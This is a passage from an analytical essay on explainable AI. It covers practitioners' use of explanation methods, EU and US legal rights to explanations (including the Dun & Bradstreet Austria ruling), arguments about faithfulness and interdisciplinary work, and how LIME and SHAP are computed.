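Assuming that affected people mainly want confidence also overlooks their need to challenge decisions. McDermid and colleagues list challenge as the purpose of explanations for prediction-recipients, and challenge, consent and control as the purposes for end users. Tomsett and colleagues likewise expect decision-subjects to want to contest or change a decision. Someone refused a loan can't do either with a false account of the reasons. The lender may prefer to reveal little, since applicants who understand the model might game it. A low standard of faithfulness would therefore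 suit the organisation giving the explanation better than the person receiving it.

A faithful explanation can still create too much confidence. The passenger's explanation of the crash is accurate, but someone who heard only that would think the car had performed well and might not learn that it reacted late. People deciding whether to get back in the car need its safety record more than an account of one manoeuvre. Similarly, Gomes and colleagues suggest showing cancer patients that the model's labels on X-rays match those of human experts, which is evidence of performance that doesn't require knowing how the model works.

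### Who uses explanations in practice

The best-known field study, *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019), found that the most common readers of explanations were the machine-learning engineers who built the models, followed by domain experts such as loan officers and content moderators. The researchers interviewed about 50 people from roughly 30 organisations. Around 20 were data scientists whose teams did not use explanation tools. The other 30 or so discussed how organisations had used them, and most of these organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works on good practice. Of the eight uses in the study's table, five were for engineers, three were for domain experts and none was for the people affected by the model's outputs.

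Interviewees gave several reasons for not showing explanations to the public. Explanations often disagreed with what domain experts believed, sometimes because the model had learned a pattern with no causal basis. Some methods were too slow to run while a customer waited, and others suggested changes that nobody could make. Explanations could also leak private data.

The engineers did find the tools useful. One company wanted to recognise drivers' facial expressions from video. It learned from explanations that its detector for raised cheeks responded to the mouth, presumably because people raise their cheeks when they smile. A safety reviewer would want to know about this kind of shortcut. But the company could review heat maps for only one video at a time, and had no meaningful way to combine them across 100 million frames. None of the interviewees reported deploying global explanations,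 which McDermid and colleagues think regulators need before approval.

The interviews also show a weakness in how organisations judged explanations. Many treated domain experts' opinions as the correct answer and tried to minimise the difference between the explanation and the expert's intuition. One organisation that worked with lenders found that LIME's explanations matched human intuition less well than a rival method's. Comparing explanations with intuition tests whether they are plausible, so a faithful explanation will fail if the model really does use a strange feature.

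These interviews are several years old, but a recent survey found some of the same problems. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, questioned 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Twenty wanted to increase trust and 18 wanted to debug models, while only three mentioned compliance with regulations (respondents could choose several goals). Fifteen compared explanations with expert knowledge, but eight either did not check faithfulness or assumed it. Twenty-six said the methods had helped them at least moderately. The researchers caution that people who had found explanations useful may have been more likely to respond, and that practitioners sometimes like explanations they have misunderstood. None of these studies followed an accident investigator or a court, so they provide little evidence about whether explanations would help after a crash.

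Fifteen of the 34 had also struggled to explain results to end users. *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025) gives some idea of why. In this experiment, developers had to explain an image-based model to its intended users. Most described the model as a whole by giving technical information about training and evaluation. For individual results, 98% of solutions highlighted parts of the image, often without guidance on how to interpret the highlighting. The developers mostly used whatever methods software libraries offered.

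Policies may not change this much. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026) cites 22 interviews by Cools at the BBC, where explainability was part of the official AI principles but teams interpreted and applied it differently.

Developers' assumptions can be far from users' needs, as they were in the Norwegian hospital project that Sporsem and colleagues followed. Because the developers wanted technical explanations themselves, they expected clinicians to want them too. Asking the clinicians produced no useful answer, so the developers showed them predictions without explanations and waited for questions. The model put the second infant's risk of cerebral palsy at 1%, but a specialist was slightly worried and asked to see what the model had detected in the video. The team then made a graph showing a separate risk for every five seconds of video.

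For the eighth infant, the model gave a risk of 76%, but the clinicians thought the risk was low. The specialist watched the video again and reassessed the child. The clinicians kept their conclusion but decided to monitor the child more closely. The researcher who observed them spent 73 hours in the clinic, so this is much better evidence of actual use than a survey. However, the hospital and one of the study's authors may profit if the system goes on sale.

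The graph gave clinicians a reason to look again, but it showed only more of the model's outputs, not what produced them. Sporsem and colleagues warn that this can create an illusion of understanding. With the third infant, the specialist replayed the last 30 seconds, where the graph showed a higher risk, and noticed a clenched fist. She said she could now compare what she saw with what the model saw. But the graph showed only when the risk rose, and the network may have responded to something other than the fist.

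## What the law means by an explanation

Two European Union laws can require a bank to give a loan applicant an explanation, even if the bank would rather not. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, governs the use of personal data. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026, regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. The two laws require different explanations for different people, and parts of the AI Act do not apply yet.

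### The GDPR and "the logic involved"

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a computer makes without human involvement and that have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision.

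Article 15 of the GDPR lets the person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in the decision, as well as the decision's significance and likely consequences. Articles 13 and 14 require the organisation to provide the same information when it obtains the data, even if the person doesn't ask.

Recital 71 of the GDPR mentions a right to "an explanation of the decision". Recitals are part of the preamble and do not bind organisations as the articles do, so lawyers argued for years about whether the right existed. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) concluded that the GDPR gave no general right to an explanation, and that the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) would have to settle what it did require, which the court did in February 2025.

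### A refused phone contract

In the CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. An earlier CJEU ruling, *SCHUFA*, covers cases like this, where one company supplies the assessment and another acts on it. As Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains, a credit score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract.

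CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to tell her about the logic involved. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected anything beyond what it had already told her. It had given her a score and said that certain social and demographic data had equal weight in it. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that this was not enough for her to understand how the company had reached the score. CK then asked the City of Vienna to enforce the judgment. The city refused because it thought the company had met its obligation, even though the company had told her nothing more.

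CK challenged this in Vienna's administrative court, which asked an expert what the company would have to disclose. The expert's list included the personal data used (such as date of birth, address and sex), the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert said the company should also provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check this information.

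CK had good reason to check Dun & Bradstreet's account. The information it gave her showed that her credit standing was very good, yet the actual assessment treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The Vienna court saw clear signs that the account was false.

The court asked the CJEU what "meaningful information" has to contain, whether it must allow the person to verify that it is accurate, and what should happen if it includes trade secrets or other people's data. The CJEU held that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, because without one they could not effectively contest the decision. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and the person must be able to understand which of their data the company used. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, but a company cannot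 avoid explaining a calculation on the grounds that it is complex. For a credit profile, a national court might accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement. If Dun & Bradstreet's actual assessment of CK differed from the one it described to her, the company has to explain the difference. However, the CJEU did not adopt the expert's list, and CK might struggle to detect a false explanation without that list. She can use her general right of access to check that the company holds the correct data about her, but not to see how the company used that data.

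The CJEU's answer on trade secrets helps with this problem. A company that considers some of the information secret must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow Austria's rule, which generally denied access wherever it would compromise a trade secret. A judge could therefore read the formula, compare it with the company's plain-language explanation, and give CK only the explanation. The Austrian courts will decide whether that happens, because the CJEU interprets EU law but does not decide the dispute (CJEU press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025).

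### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US law requires something simpler. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns down an applicant must give specific reasons on request, whether a person or a computer made the decision. The official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Act, says that a lender with a scoring system must disclose the factors that actually counted in the decision, even if the applicant cannot see how they relate to creditworthiness. It gives the age of a car as an example. Like the CJEU, the commentary treats faithfulness as more important than plausibility.

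But the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The lender can also choose how to select the main reasons. It can compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just passed. The two comparisons could produce different reasons for the same refusal. American applicants therefore get a short, readable list, but it may not tell them much about the procedure, which the CJEU requires companies to explain.

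### What the AI Act requires, and when

The AI Act places most of its duties on providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and on deployers, the organisations that use them. Three of its articles deal with understanding the output of "high-risk" systems.

| Article | Who has the duty | Who benefits | What they should get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | Deployer | Enough transparency and instructions to interpret the output and use it appropriately |
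| 14 | Provider and deployer | People overseeing the system | The means to oversee it without relying on it too much |
| 86 | Deployer | People affected by a decision | A clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

All three were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July, however, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed Articles 13 and 14, partly because the technical standards were late. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The later date would probably apply to the hospital's cancer classifier. Self-driving cars come under separate vehicle legislation, so Articles 13 and 14 do not apply to them directly.

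Article 13 does not prescribe a method. Bordt and colleagues studied a draft with very similar wording and thought it required transparency, but not necessarily an explanation in the computer science sense. For example, a radiologist might be able to interpret a "cancer" result without a heat map by knowing how often the classifier is wrong about patients of the same age.

*Article 86*, titled "Right to explanation of individual decision-making", covers only Annex III systems, so it gives no rights to a patient whose scan a medical device has misread or a pedestrian whom a self-driving car has hit. It also excludes AI used as a safety component in critical infrastructure, such as road traffic management or the water supply. However, *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, notes that the right extends to decisions in which a human took part. Article 22 of the GDPR does not cover such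 decisions. A bank might be able to satisfy Article 86 by saying that a credit score counted for half of the decision and the applicant's debts for the rest, which would explain the decision but not the score.

It is also unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. The July regulation did not postpone Article 86, so as worded, the article has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that define which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The Act also exempts high-risk systems already on the market at that point, unless their design later changes significantly. Read literally, these provisions would leave someone turned down today by a bank's existing system without a claim under Article 86, though they might have one under the GDPR.

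Specialists found the Act difficult to apply even before the postponement. *From Regulation to Interaction* (Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci, 2025) reports interviews conducted between December 2024 and March 2025 with eight people in Europe who worked in AI law, compliance or development. The interviewees said there was no agreed definition of explainability and that the Act did not specify what counted as transparent. One described SHAP as too technical for most end users. Several feared that companies would respond to vague rules by giving superficial explanations just to comply. They wanted clearer standards, rules for individual sectors, and "regulatory sandboxes" in which companies could safely test ways of complying.

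Dhaini and colleagues approached 50 people but interviewed only eight, which is a small sample. Two interviewees also gave the opinion that making a model easier to interpret reduces its accuracy. The interviewees' complaint about missing guidance is easier to confirm. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard that gives companies a presumption of compliance, and it concerns quality management. According to Kowalski (2026), the European Commission's guidance on which systems are high-risk was still a draft in August.

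### The argument from opposed interests

Better guidance would not satisfy Bordt and colleagues, who argue that post-hoc explanations are the wrong tool for these laws. They focus on local explanations of decisions about individuals, such as a bank's refusal of a loan. Their argument has five premises:

1. The organisation giving the explanation and the person receiving it often have opposed interests.
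2. Post-hoc methods leave the organisation many choices, and nothing about the model makes one of the resulting explanations uniquely correct.
3. The organisation can therefore choose an explanation that protects it.
4. People need true explanations in order to contest a decision or to do better next time, which is what the law wants to make possible.
5. Outside examiners cannot solve the problem, because anyone with enough access to check the explanations would do better to test the system directly.

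They conclude that post-hoc explanations cannot achieve the law's aims where interests conflict.

The parties' interests conflicted in CK's case, in which the company went to court to avoid disclosing more. A hospital's interests conflict less with those of the developer of its software, and Bordt and colleagues treat medical diagnosis as cooperative to a degree. They add that giving a false explanation is riskier in a long relationship than in a single exchange. A car manufacturer that needs the same regulator's approval for every new model has more to lose by misleading it than a bank has by misleading an applicant who won't return.

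Bordt and colleagues ran several methods on public data sets to show how much choice the organisation has. Four methods gave very different explanations of one model's prediction about one person's income. SHAP gave a large share of the importance to the first of 12 features, while DiCE, which uses counterfactuals, gave the largest share to the ninth. On a German credit data set with 20 features, a common type of opaque model had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. The comparison group also mattered. In a constructed example with two groups of people, SHAP attributed almost the whole result to one feature when it compared a person with their own group, and to another when it compared them with everyone. An organisation has all this choice even when it uses the methods as intended, and other researchers have shown that it can also rig them.

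This shows that many explanations are possible, but not that they are false. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that an extra €10,000 of income would have secured the loan. Anyone with access to the model can check this by entering the higher income. The other hundred counterfactuals may be equally true, and one of them may be that the bank would have approved the same application from a man. The bank can mention only the income. Its explanation would be faithful to the model but would hide the applicant's best reason to contest the decision.

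They also found that a linear regression (which adds up weighted inputs) and a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) agreed on 94% of predictions on a diabetes data set, yet SHAP's explanations of a shared prediction differed between the two models. Faithful explanations should sometimes differ like this, because two models can reach the same answer in different ways. The danger is that a bank with several equally accurate models could pick the one whose explanations look most innocent.

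The premise that people need true explanations is hard to dispute, but an explanation can be useful without being complete. If CK had learned only that Dun & Bradstreet was using an old address, she could have had it corrected.

Bordt and colleagues say that once outside examiners can put their own inputs into a model, they can test it for discrimination and ignore the bank's explanations. Even access to the source code and training data would not give examiners a correct explanation to compare with the bank's. Bordt and colleagues accept that the examiner's tests may resemble explanation methods, as long as the examiner designs and runs them, so their argument is mainly against letting an interested party explain itself.

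Regulators could also remove much of the organisation's choice by making every lender use the same method, settings and comparison group, and could check a sample of explanations by rerunning the model. Official fuel-economy tests similarly make car makers use the same driving pattern, even though no pattern is uniquely correct. Bordt and colleagues would presumably reply that the regulator should test the lender's decisions instead. Those tests might show that a model treats men and women equally across 10,000 applications, but CK would still not know why it had rejected hers. Even with a fixed method, the lender would keep some discretion, since it could choose a model with the explanations in mind.

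A developer seeking certification also has an interest in the outcome, so a safety reviewer should be as wary of the heat maps the developer chooses as an applicant should be of the counterfactual a bank chooses. But the reviewer is in a stronger position because they can withhold approval until they have run their own tests.

### Using an explanation to contest a decision

Even a true and relevant explanation does little to help someone contest a decision if they have nobody to take it to. In *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experts from European universities and public institutions about how explanation and contestation fit together. The experts sorted 40 cards, each describing a way to explain or contest a decision, into their own categories. They then read about an algorithm that the French family benefits agency uses to detect welfare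 fraud, and considered it from the points of view of the agency and a fictional claimant whom the algorithm had flagged.

The experts thought that explanation and contestation work better when connected. They also distinguished between contesting a decision in court and through other channels, and between individual and collective action. Collective action matters because one person's explanation may not reveal a pattern. If the algorithm wrongly flagged single parents more often than couples, for instance, a claimant might learn only that she was flagged because her income had changed suddenly, and not know that others were in the same position. Claimants who compared their results could notice the pattern.

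Schmude and colleagues also distinguish descriptive from normative explainability, which resembles the difference between describing how a model produced an output and justifying that output. Some legal scholars think the justification is what matters. Bordt and colleagues cite Hildebrandt's view that data protection law requires organisations to justify automated decisions, not to explain the program's heuristics. The claimant might understand that a change in her income raised her score, but object that this is no reason to suspect anyone of fraud. She might also object to the agency scoring claimants at all. The experts warned that neither explanation nor contestation is effective if the policy behind a system conflicts with the values of trustworthy AI.

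These were experts' opinions about an imagined claimant, so they do not show how often explanations help real people overturn decisions. CK's case suggests that overturning one can take persistence. The CJEU ruled more than five years after the Austrian judgment in her favour, and the dispute over her €10 phone contract then went back to Vienna.

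## The argument that explainable AI needs many disciplines

Working out what CK should learn about her credit score took both a technical expert and judges. Many researchers think that explainable AI needs this kind of cooperation in general. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An explanation succeeds only if it serves the purpose for which its recipient wants it.
2. Psychology, law, philosophy, design and the sciences of particular domains, such as medicine, study people's purposes and how people come to understand things.
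3. Computer science alone has no method for judging whether an explanation has served its recipient's purpose.
4. Explainable AI therefore needs those other disciplines.

### Versions of the argument

In *Explainable AI*, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) think AI researchers mostly build explanations for themselves. They compare this to Alan Cooper's account of badly designed software, which he blamed on programmers who were in charge of its design and built it for themselves. To check, they went through the reading list of a 2017 workshop on explainable AI, which members of the field had compiled. Of the 17 papers that were on topic, 11 cited no experimental research on how people explain things, and only one based its algorithm on such research. Of the 14 papers with something to evaluate, four used data from experiments on people. The researchers call this survey "merely illustrative",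 and it is now almost ten years old.

Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021) state the first premise most explicitly, in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (this is a different Langer from the one who ran the photocopier experiment). They hold that an explanation method succeeds to the extent that it satisfies what stakeholders want from a system, such as fairness or safety. The method produces information that helps someone understand the system, and that understanding helps satisfy what stakeholders want. Circumstances such as time pressure can interfere with this process.

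Langer and colleagues also distinguish two ways to satisfy a person's wish for, say, a safe system. The system may be safe, or the person may be able to tell whether it is. Explanations mainly help with the second, though someone who finds a fault can then fix it. The researchers found more than 100 publications that presented explainable AI as a way to satisfy stakeholders' wishes, but most offered no evidence that it did. None of the seven publications listed under safety tested the claim.

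Schmid and Wrede (2022), in *What is Missing in XAI So Far?*, focus on how to judge success. Developers can calculate a model's accuracy from a data set, but they need experiments with people to find out whether its output makes anyone better at a task. Schmid and Wrede borrow a demanding standard from the AI researcher Donald Michie, which is that people who receive the system's output should perform better than people who have only studied its training data. They also complain that there is little research on whether explanations are faithful, so they want more computer science as well as more psychology.

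### Taking a patient off a ventilator

The decision about when to take a patient off a ventilator helps show what each discipline could contribute. *Prediction of Weaning from Mechanical Ventilation using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Jia, Kaul and colleagues, 2021) explains that "weaning" is the process of freeing a patient from a ventilator. The patient first tries breathing with little or no help, and if this goes well, staff remove the breathing tube. If they remove it too soon, they may have to reinsert it in an emergency, but a longer stay on the ventilator brings other risks, such as infection.

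Suppose a model recommends starting a patient on a breathing trial this morning. A bar chart under the recommendation shows that the patient's breathing rate, oxygen level and sedation counted most.

**Computer science** can establish whether the chart correctly shows what the model relied on. Without that check, the chart might give breathing rate the longest bar when the model relied on the time of day when nurses record their readings. Doctors may be unable to check this themselves. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019) points out that enthusiasm for explanations in medicine rests partly on the assumption that clinicians have the technical expertise to question and debug a model.

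**Medicine** is needed to say what a clinical model predicts. *Explainable machine learning approach to predict extubation in critically ill ventilated patients* trained a model to predict removal of the breathing tube. Removal is a clear event, whereas the hospital database did not show precisely which patients had tolerated a breathing trial. But such a model learns when staff removed tubes, which may not be when patients became ready. Without a clinician to point this out, the developers might label the output "ready to breathe alone", and even a chart faithful to the model would then seem to explain a prediction the model had not made.

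**Psychology** can predict how doctors might misuse the chart. Schmid and Wrede note that inexperienced doctors who have formed a hypothesis tend to look for evidence that confirms it, and that people rely too heavily on the first information they receive. A doctor who already hopes to start weaning might see a reassuring breathing rate at the top of the chart and stop looking. A psychologist could test whether doctors make better decisions with the chart than without it, especially when the model is wrong. Only asking doctors whether they liked the chart would miss this problem.

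**Design** matters because several people will use the same screen. In *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians*, Jung, Zerlik and colleagues (2026) studied a related system that will recommend ventilator settings. They showed mock-ups to four doctors and four nurses at a German hospital, in separate groups so that the doctors would not influence the nurses. Both groups liked a first screen that showed the system's certainty and warned of unusual readings. The doctors also found a second, more detailed screen useful, but the nurses thought it contained too much and doubted they would use its bar chart in their daily work. One doctor asked what consequences to draw from the chart.

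The doctors reacted most strongly to a set of if-then rules that approximated the system's reasoning. Three of the four found the rules easy to understand, but all four thought them unsuitable for clinical work. They worried that the rules would create a false sense of security, and that less experienced staff might learn unvalidated medical rules from them. A designer who had asked only whether the rules were understandable would probably have kept them. But Jung and colleagues consulted only eight people, and the doctors came from a research group already involved in the project. The researchers also dropped the rules before the nurses saw them.

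**Law** becomes relevant if the patient cannot cope without the ventilator. Langer and colleagues warn that opaque systems make it harder to decide who is to blame, since a doctor may have had no way of knowing that an output was wrong. A lawyer could tell the developers what the hospital must be able to show afterwards. Without that advice, the chart might disappear from the screen at noon, leaving no record of what the doctor saw.

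**Philosophy** can separate the causes of the recommendation from the reasons for following it. McDermid and colleagues describe the purposes for which people want explanations as broadly ethical. Some of the relevant reasons are not in the data, and *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Mechanical Ventilation Weaning Success* warns that it may be hard to build patients' beliefs and personal choices into these systems. For example, a patient may have said she would not want the tube put back if her breathing failed. This affects when staff should take the tube out, but it would not be in the chart. Doctors think about such things every day, so the hospital may not need a philosopher. But developers who overlook the distinction between causes and reasons could present the chart as a complete case for starting the trial.

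### An experiment with 194 developers

If the argument is right, people with only technical training should be bad at explaining models to others. *Policy alone is probably not the solution* tested this on 194 students in a graduate course on software engineering and machine learning. Most had some experience as data scientists or software engineers, if only from an internship. Each spent about eight hours writing a general description of an imaginary device and an explanation of an individual result. The device uses pictures of the eye to grade diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. The paper focuses on the general descriptions written for nurses and the explanations of individual results written for patients.

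In the first of two experiments, the researchers randomly divided 124 students into six groups. Every group received a policy requiring clear explanations in plain language. Three groups got only a single sentence, and the other three also got a detailed list of requirements. The policy's stated purpose was either to help people work with AI or to preserve their dignity, and some versions stated no purpose. In the second experiment, the other 70 students all received the detailed requirements and were graded on whether they met them. No group worked without a policy, so the results do not measure the effect of having one.

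The wording of the policy made little difference. Grading made students comply with more of the requirements, but many still left out required information. Only 20% of the graded students reported which personal data the device had used, and 47% explained how to report misuse or harm. The detailed version of the policy asked for language that a 13- or 14-year-old could read, but across both experiments only four explanations for patients passed the researchers' readability test.

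The researchers also judged the quality of the explanations, whether or not they complied with the policy:

| Problem | Share of explanations |
|---|---|
| Reader would need expertise in machine learning | 88% |
| Explanation ignored how people would use the device | 66% |
| Patient would need medical expertise | 22% of those for patients |

Grading improved only the students' attention to how people would use the device. One student explained a patient's result by printing the SHAP values for the top row of pixels as a list of numbers. Another told the patient that the scan showed a serious condition that could lead to blindness and that they should see an eye specialist urgently. The researchers had consulted clinicians, and even the better explanations usually contained more information than those clinicians wanted.

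These results are good evidence that developers should not have to write such explanations without help, but the results may exaggerate the problem. The students had no access to clinicians, but a company making a medical device probably would have. The researchers had interviewed medical professionals and patients beforehand, but they judged the explanations themselves instead of testing them on nurses or patients. They acknowledge that their backgrounds may have made them harsher than ordinary users. They therefore did not directly measure whether the explanations succeeded by the standard of the argument's first premise.

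The experiment also included no mixed teams. Researchers could test whether other disciplines would have helped by giving the same device to mixed teams and to purely technical ones, then comparing how well nurses and patients used the results. Miller and colleagues, Langer and colleagues, and Schmid and Wrede report no such comparison. Training might work as well as recruiting specialists. The researchers who ran the experiment suggest teaching developers to interview users and test explanations on them, and a few students wrote suitable explanations after the same short course as everyone else.

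### Measuring faithfulness without psychology

One objection is that computer scientists can already judge an explanation's most important property, its faithfulness, without a doctor's help. If the bar chart shows that breathing rate mattered most, they can alter the breathing rate in the patient's record and see how much the recommendation changes. Schmid and Wrede agree that researchers mainly assess faithfulness by altering inputs like this, but consider the methods immature.

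The third premise is therefore too broad if it means that computer science can contribute nothing to judging success. Computer scientists can test whether a chart is faithful without studying its readers, and a chart that fails this test will not serve anyone who needs to know how the model works. A narrower version of the premise is still true, because computer scientists can't tell whether a chart helps its readers without studying them. A nurse, for example, may have no idea what to do with a faithful chart.

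A developer looking for a bug may need little from an explanation beyond faithfulness. Developers know what the chart means and can check whether their repair worked, so computer scientists know how to study this purpose.

Relying on psychology alone would be worse. Miller and colleagues report that people often judge an explanation more by its usefulness and relevance than by whether its stated cause is probably true. In experiments by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, people disproportionately preferred simple explanations to more likely ones. A team that tailored its explanations to these preferences without checking faithfulness could end up with something like the if-then rules that the doctors in Jung and colleagues' study rejected.

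### The cost of working together

People from different disciplines also find it hard to work together. Some of the experts Schmude and colleagues interviewed did not know the word "contestability", although designers have written a lot about it. One used "redress" instead. Another said that in their experience "the different disciplines are not talking to each other", and described collaboration as "painful". Someone who had worked in both law and technology found it hard to discuss a system without getting lost in details or generalising too much.

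Shared definitions may not resolve disagreements between disciplines. Graziani and colleagues held an online meeting of 18 experts in 2021 and drew on eight disciplines to write a shared vocabulary. They define an intelligible machine-learning system as "an understandable system with inherent interpretability", which will not help a lawyer and an engineer who already disagree about what "interpretability" means. The two might make more progress by agreeing on what a doctor should be able to do after reading a particular chart.

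The experts Schmude and colleagues interviewed still thought collaboration was worth the effort. One said legal scholars could give designers' advice "a bit more punch", because a company that ignores it might be unable to sell its system in some countries. Avoiding collaboration also doesn't remove the disagreements. If a developer and a hospital's lawyer mean different things by "transparent", it is cheaper to discover this before the hospital buys the system. The effort of collaborating is a better reason to choose carefully which disciplines a project needs than to leave them all out.

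### When "interdisciplinary" replaces a goal

Calls to involve more disciplines can also substitute for deciding what an explanation should achieve. *Why Is the Current XAI Not Meeting the Expectations?*, an opinion piece in Communications of the ACM, argues that the future success of explainable AI lies at the intersection of fields including ethics, law, psychology, sociology and human-centred design. It asks companies to be honest about why they use explanations and recommends a list of questions that users might put to a system, but it proposes no test of whether involving these fields has worked. A hospital could follow this advice and hire specialists from several of these fields without specifying which decision its explanations should improve.

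The argument's defenders can reply that other disciplines help make goals more precise. *What Clinicians Want* (2019), a pilot study with ten clinical stakeholders, defined explainability in healthcare as a set of measurable attributes that help clinicians calibrate their trust in a model. For the ventilator, this might mean that doctors who see the chart reject more of the model's bad recommendations than doctors who don't, without rejecting more of the good ones. If the chart doesn't have this effect, the steps that Langer and colleagues describe can help find the reason. The chart may have left out something important, the doctors may have misunderstood it, or they may have understood it but had no use for it.

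However, Langer and colleagues illustrate their approach with hypothetical scenarios and assign many of the tasks to several disciplines. For example, psychologists, philosophers and legal scholars define when a stakeholder's wish has been satisfied, with advice from computer scientists and domain experts. A project manager would still have to choose who makes the final decision.

### Which explanations need other disciplines

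Even Miller and colleagues do not argue that explainable AI needs many disciplines in the strong sense that nobody can properly develop an explanation method without them. They don't want every paper to include experiments on people, they accept substitutes for such experiments, especially at an early stage, and they consider purely computational problems worth studying. They also praise the LIME paper, which cited none of the social science they looked for in their survey but reported its own experiments on how people evaluate explanations.

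A weaker and much more plausible claim is that other disciplines become necessary when someone outside the development team has to use an explanation to make a real decision. The students could operate the explanation software, but most could not turn its output into something a nurse or patient could use. The Norwegian developers who worked on predicting cerebral palsy also misjudged what clinicians wanted until they watched the clinicians work.

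The example of LIME suggests that even then, a project may need another discipline's methods more than it needs that discipline's specialists. Computer scientists can learn to run an experiment on users, but they cannot quickly learn what an intensive care doctor knows. Which specialists a team needs therefore depends on the decision and on what the developers can learn to do themselves.

Explanations in a safety case fall under the weaker claim, because a reviewer has to use them to decide whether a system is safe enough. Jia and colleagues want explanations to help show that a ventilator model relies on valid clinical factors. Computer scientists can find out which factors the model uses, but clinicians have to judge which of them are valid, and experiments have to test whether reviewers would notice an invalid one.

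## How post-hoc explanations are computed and whether they are true of the model

Jia and colleagues would use explanation methods to find out which factors a ventilator model relies on, so that clinicians can judge whether those factors are valid. The best-known methods are LIME, SHAP, gradient maps and counterfactuals, which all work out how a model's output would respond to changes in its input.

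Two simple braking systems make the methods easier to compare. Each has a camera and a radar. The AND system brakes if both detect an obstacle, and the OR system brakes if at least one does. In the table, 1 means that the system brakes.

| Camera detects | Radar detects | AND system | OR system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Yes | No | 0 | 1 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| No | No | 0 | 0 |

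Suppose both sensors detect an obstacle and both systems brake. If dirt had covered the camera, the OR system would still have braked, but the AND system would not have. A safety reviewer would want to know about this difference. Systems with four possible inputs are simple enough to understand without an explanation method, but networks with thousands of inputs could differ in the same way.

### LIME

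Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a simple model around a single input. It works as follows:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of an image.
2. Make many altered copies, each with a random selection of parts missing. For images, LIME paints the missing patches grey.
3. Run the opaque model on every copy and record its outputs.
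4. Give each copy a weight, so that copies closer to the original count for more.
5. Fit a simple model to the recorded outputs. This is usually a weighted sum of a few parts, and the weights in the sum are the explanation.

If $f$ is the opaque model, $g$ is a candidate simple model and $x$ is the original input, LIME looks for the $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

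Here $z$ is an altered copy and $z'$ is the list of parts it still has. $D$ measures the distance between the copy and the original, $\sigma$ sets the width of the neighbourhood, and $\Omega$ penalises complicated explanations, for instance by forbidding more than ten parts.

For the braking systems, the "parts" are the two detections, $c$ for the camera and $r$ for the radar. If all four rows of the table count equally, the best fits are $-0.25 + 0.5c + 0.5r$ for the AND system and $0.25 + 0.5c + 0.5r$ for the OR system, so both sensors get a weight of 0.5 in both systems. But if $\sigma$ is so small that the row with no detections hardly counts, the weights approach 1 for the AND system and 0 for the OR system. Whoever chooses $\sigma$ therefore influences whether the reader can tell the two systems apart from the weights.

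Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful simple model if the opaque one is very non-linear even close to the input. The choice of parts can also rule out the correct explanation. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", greying out patches will not reveal that the colour was responsible. LIME also chooses its copies at random, so two runs can give different explanations. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines this source of uncertainty.

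LIME can still find real faults. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a classifier that sorted online messages into "atheism" and "Christianity" with 94% accuracy. LIME gave high weights to words like "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training messages, 99% of them about atheism. The classifier was relying on a shortcut that would not work on messages from elsewhere.

### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP on a method from game theory, the Shapley value, which divides a payoff among players who earned it together. In SHAP, the features are the players and the model's output is the payoff. Imagine revealing the features to the model one at a time and noting how much the output changes when feature $i$ appears. This change is the feature's marginal contribution, and it can depend on which features came earlier. The Shapley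 value is its average over every possible order:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

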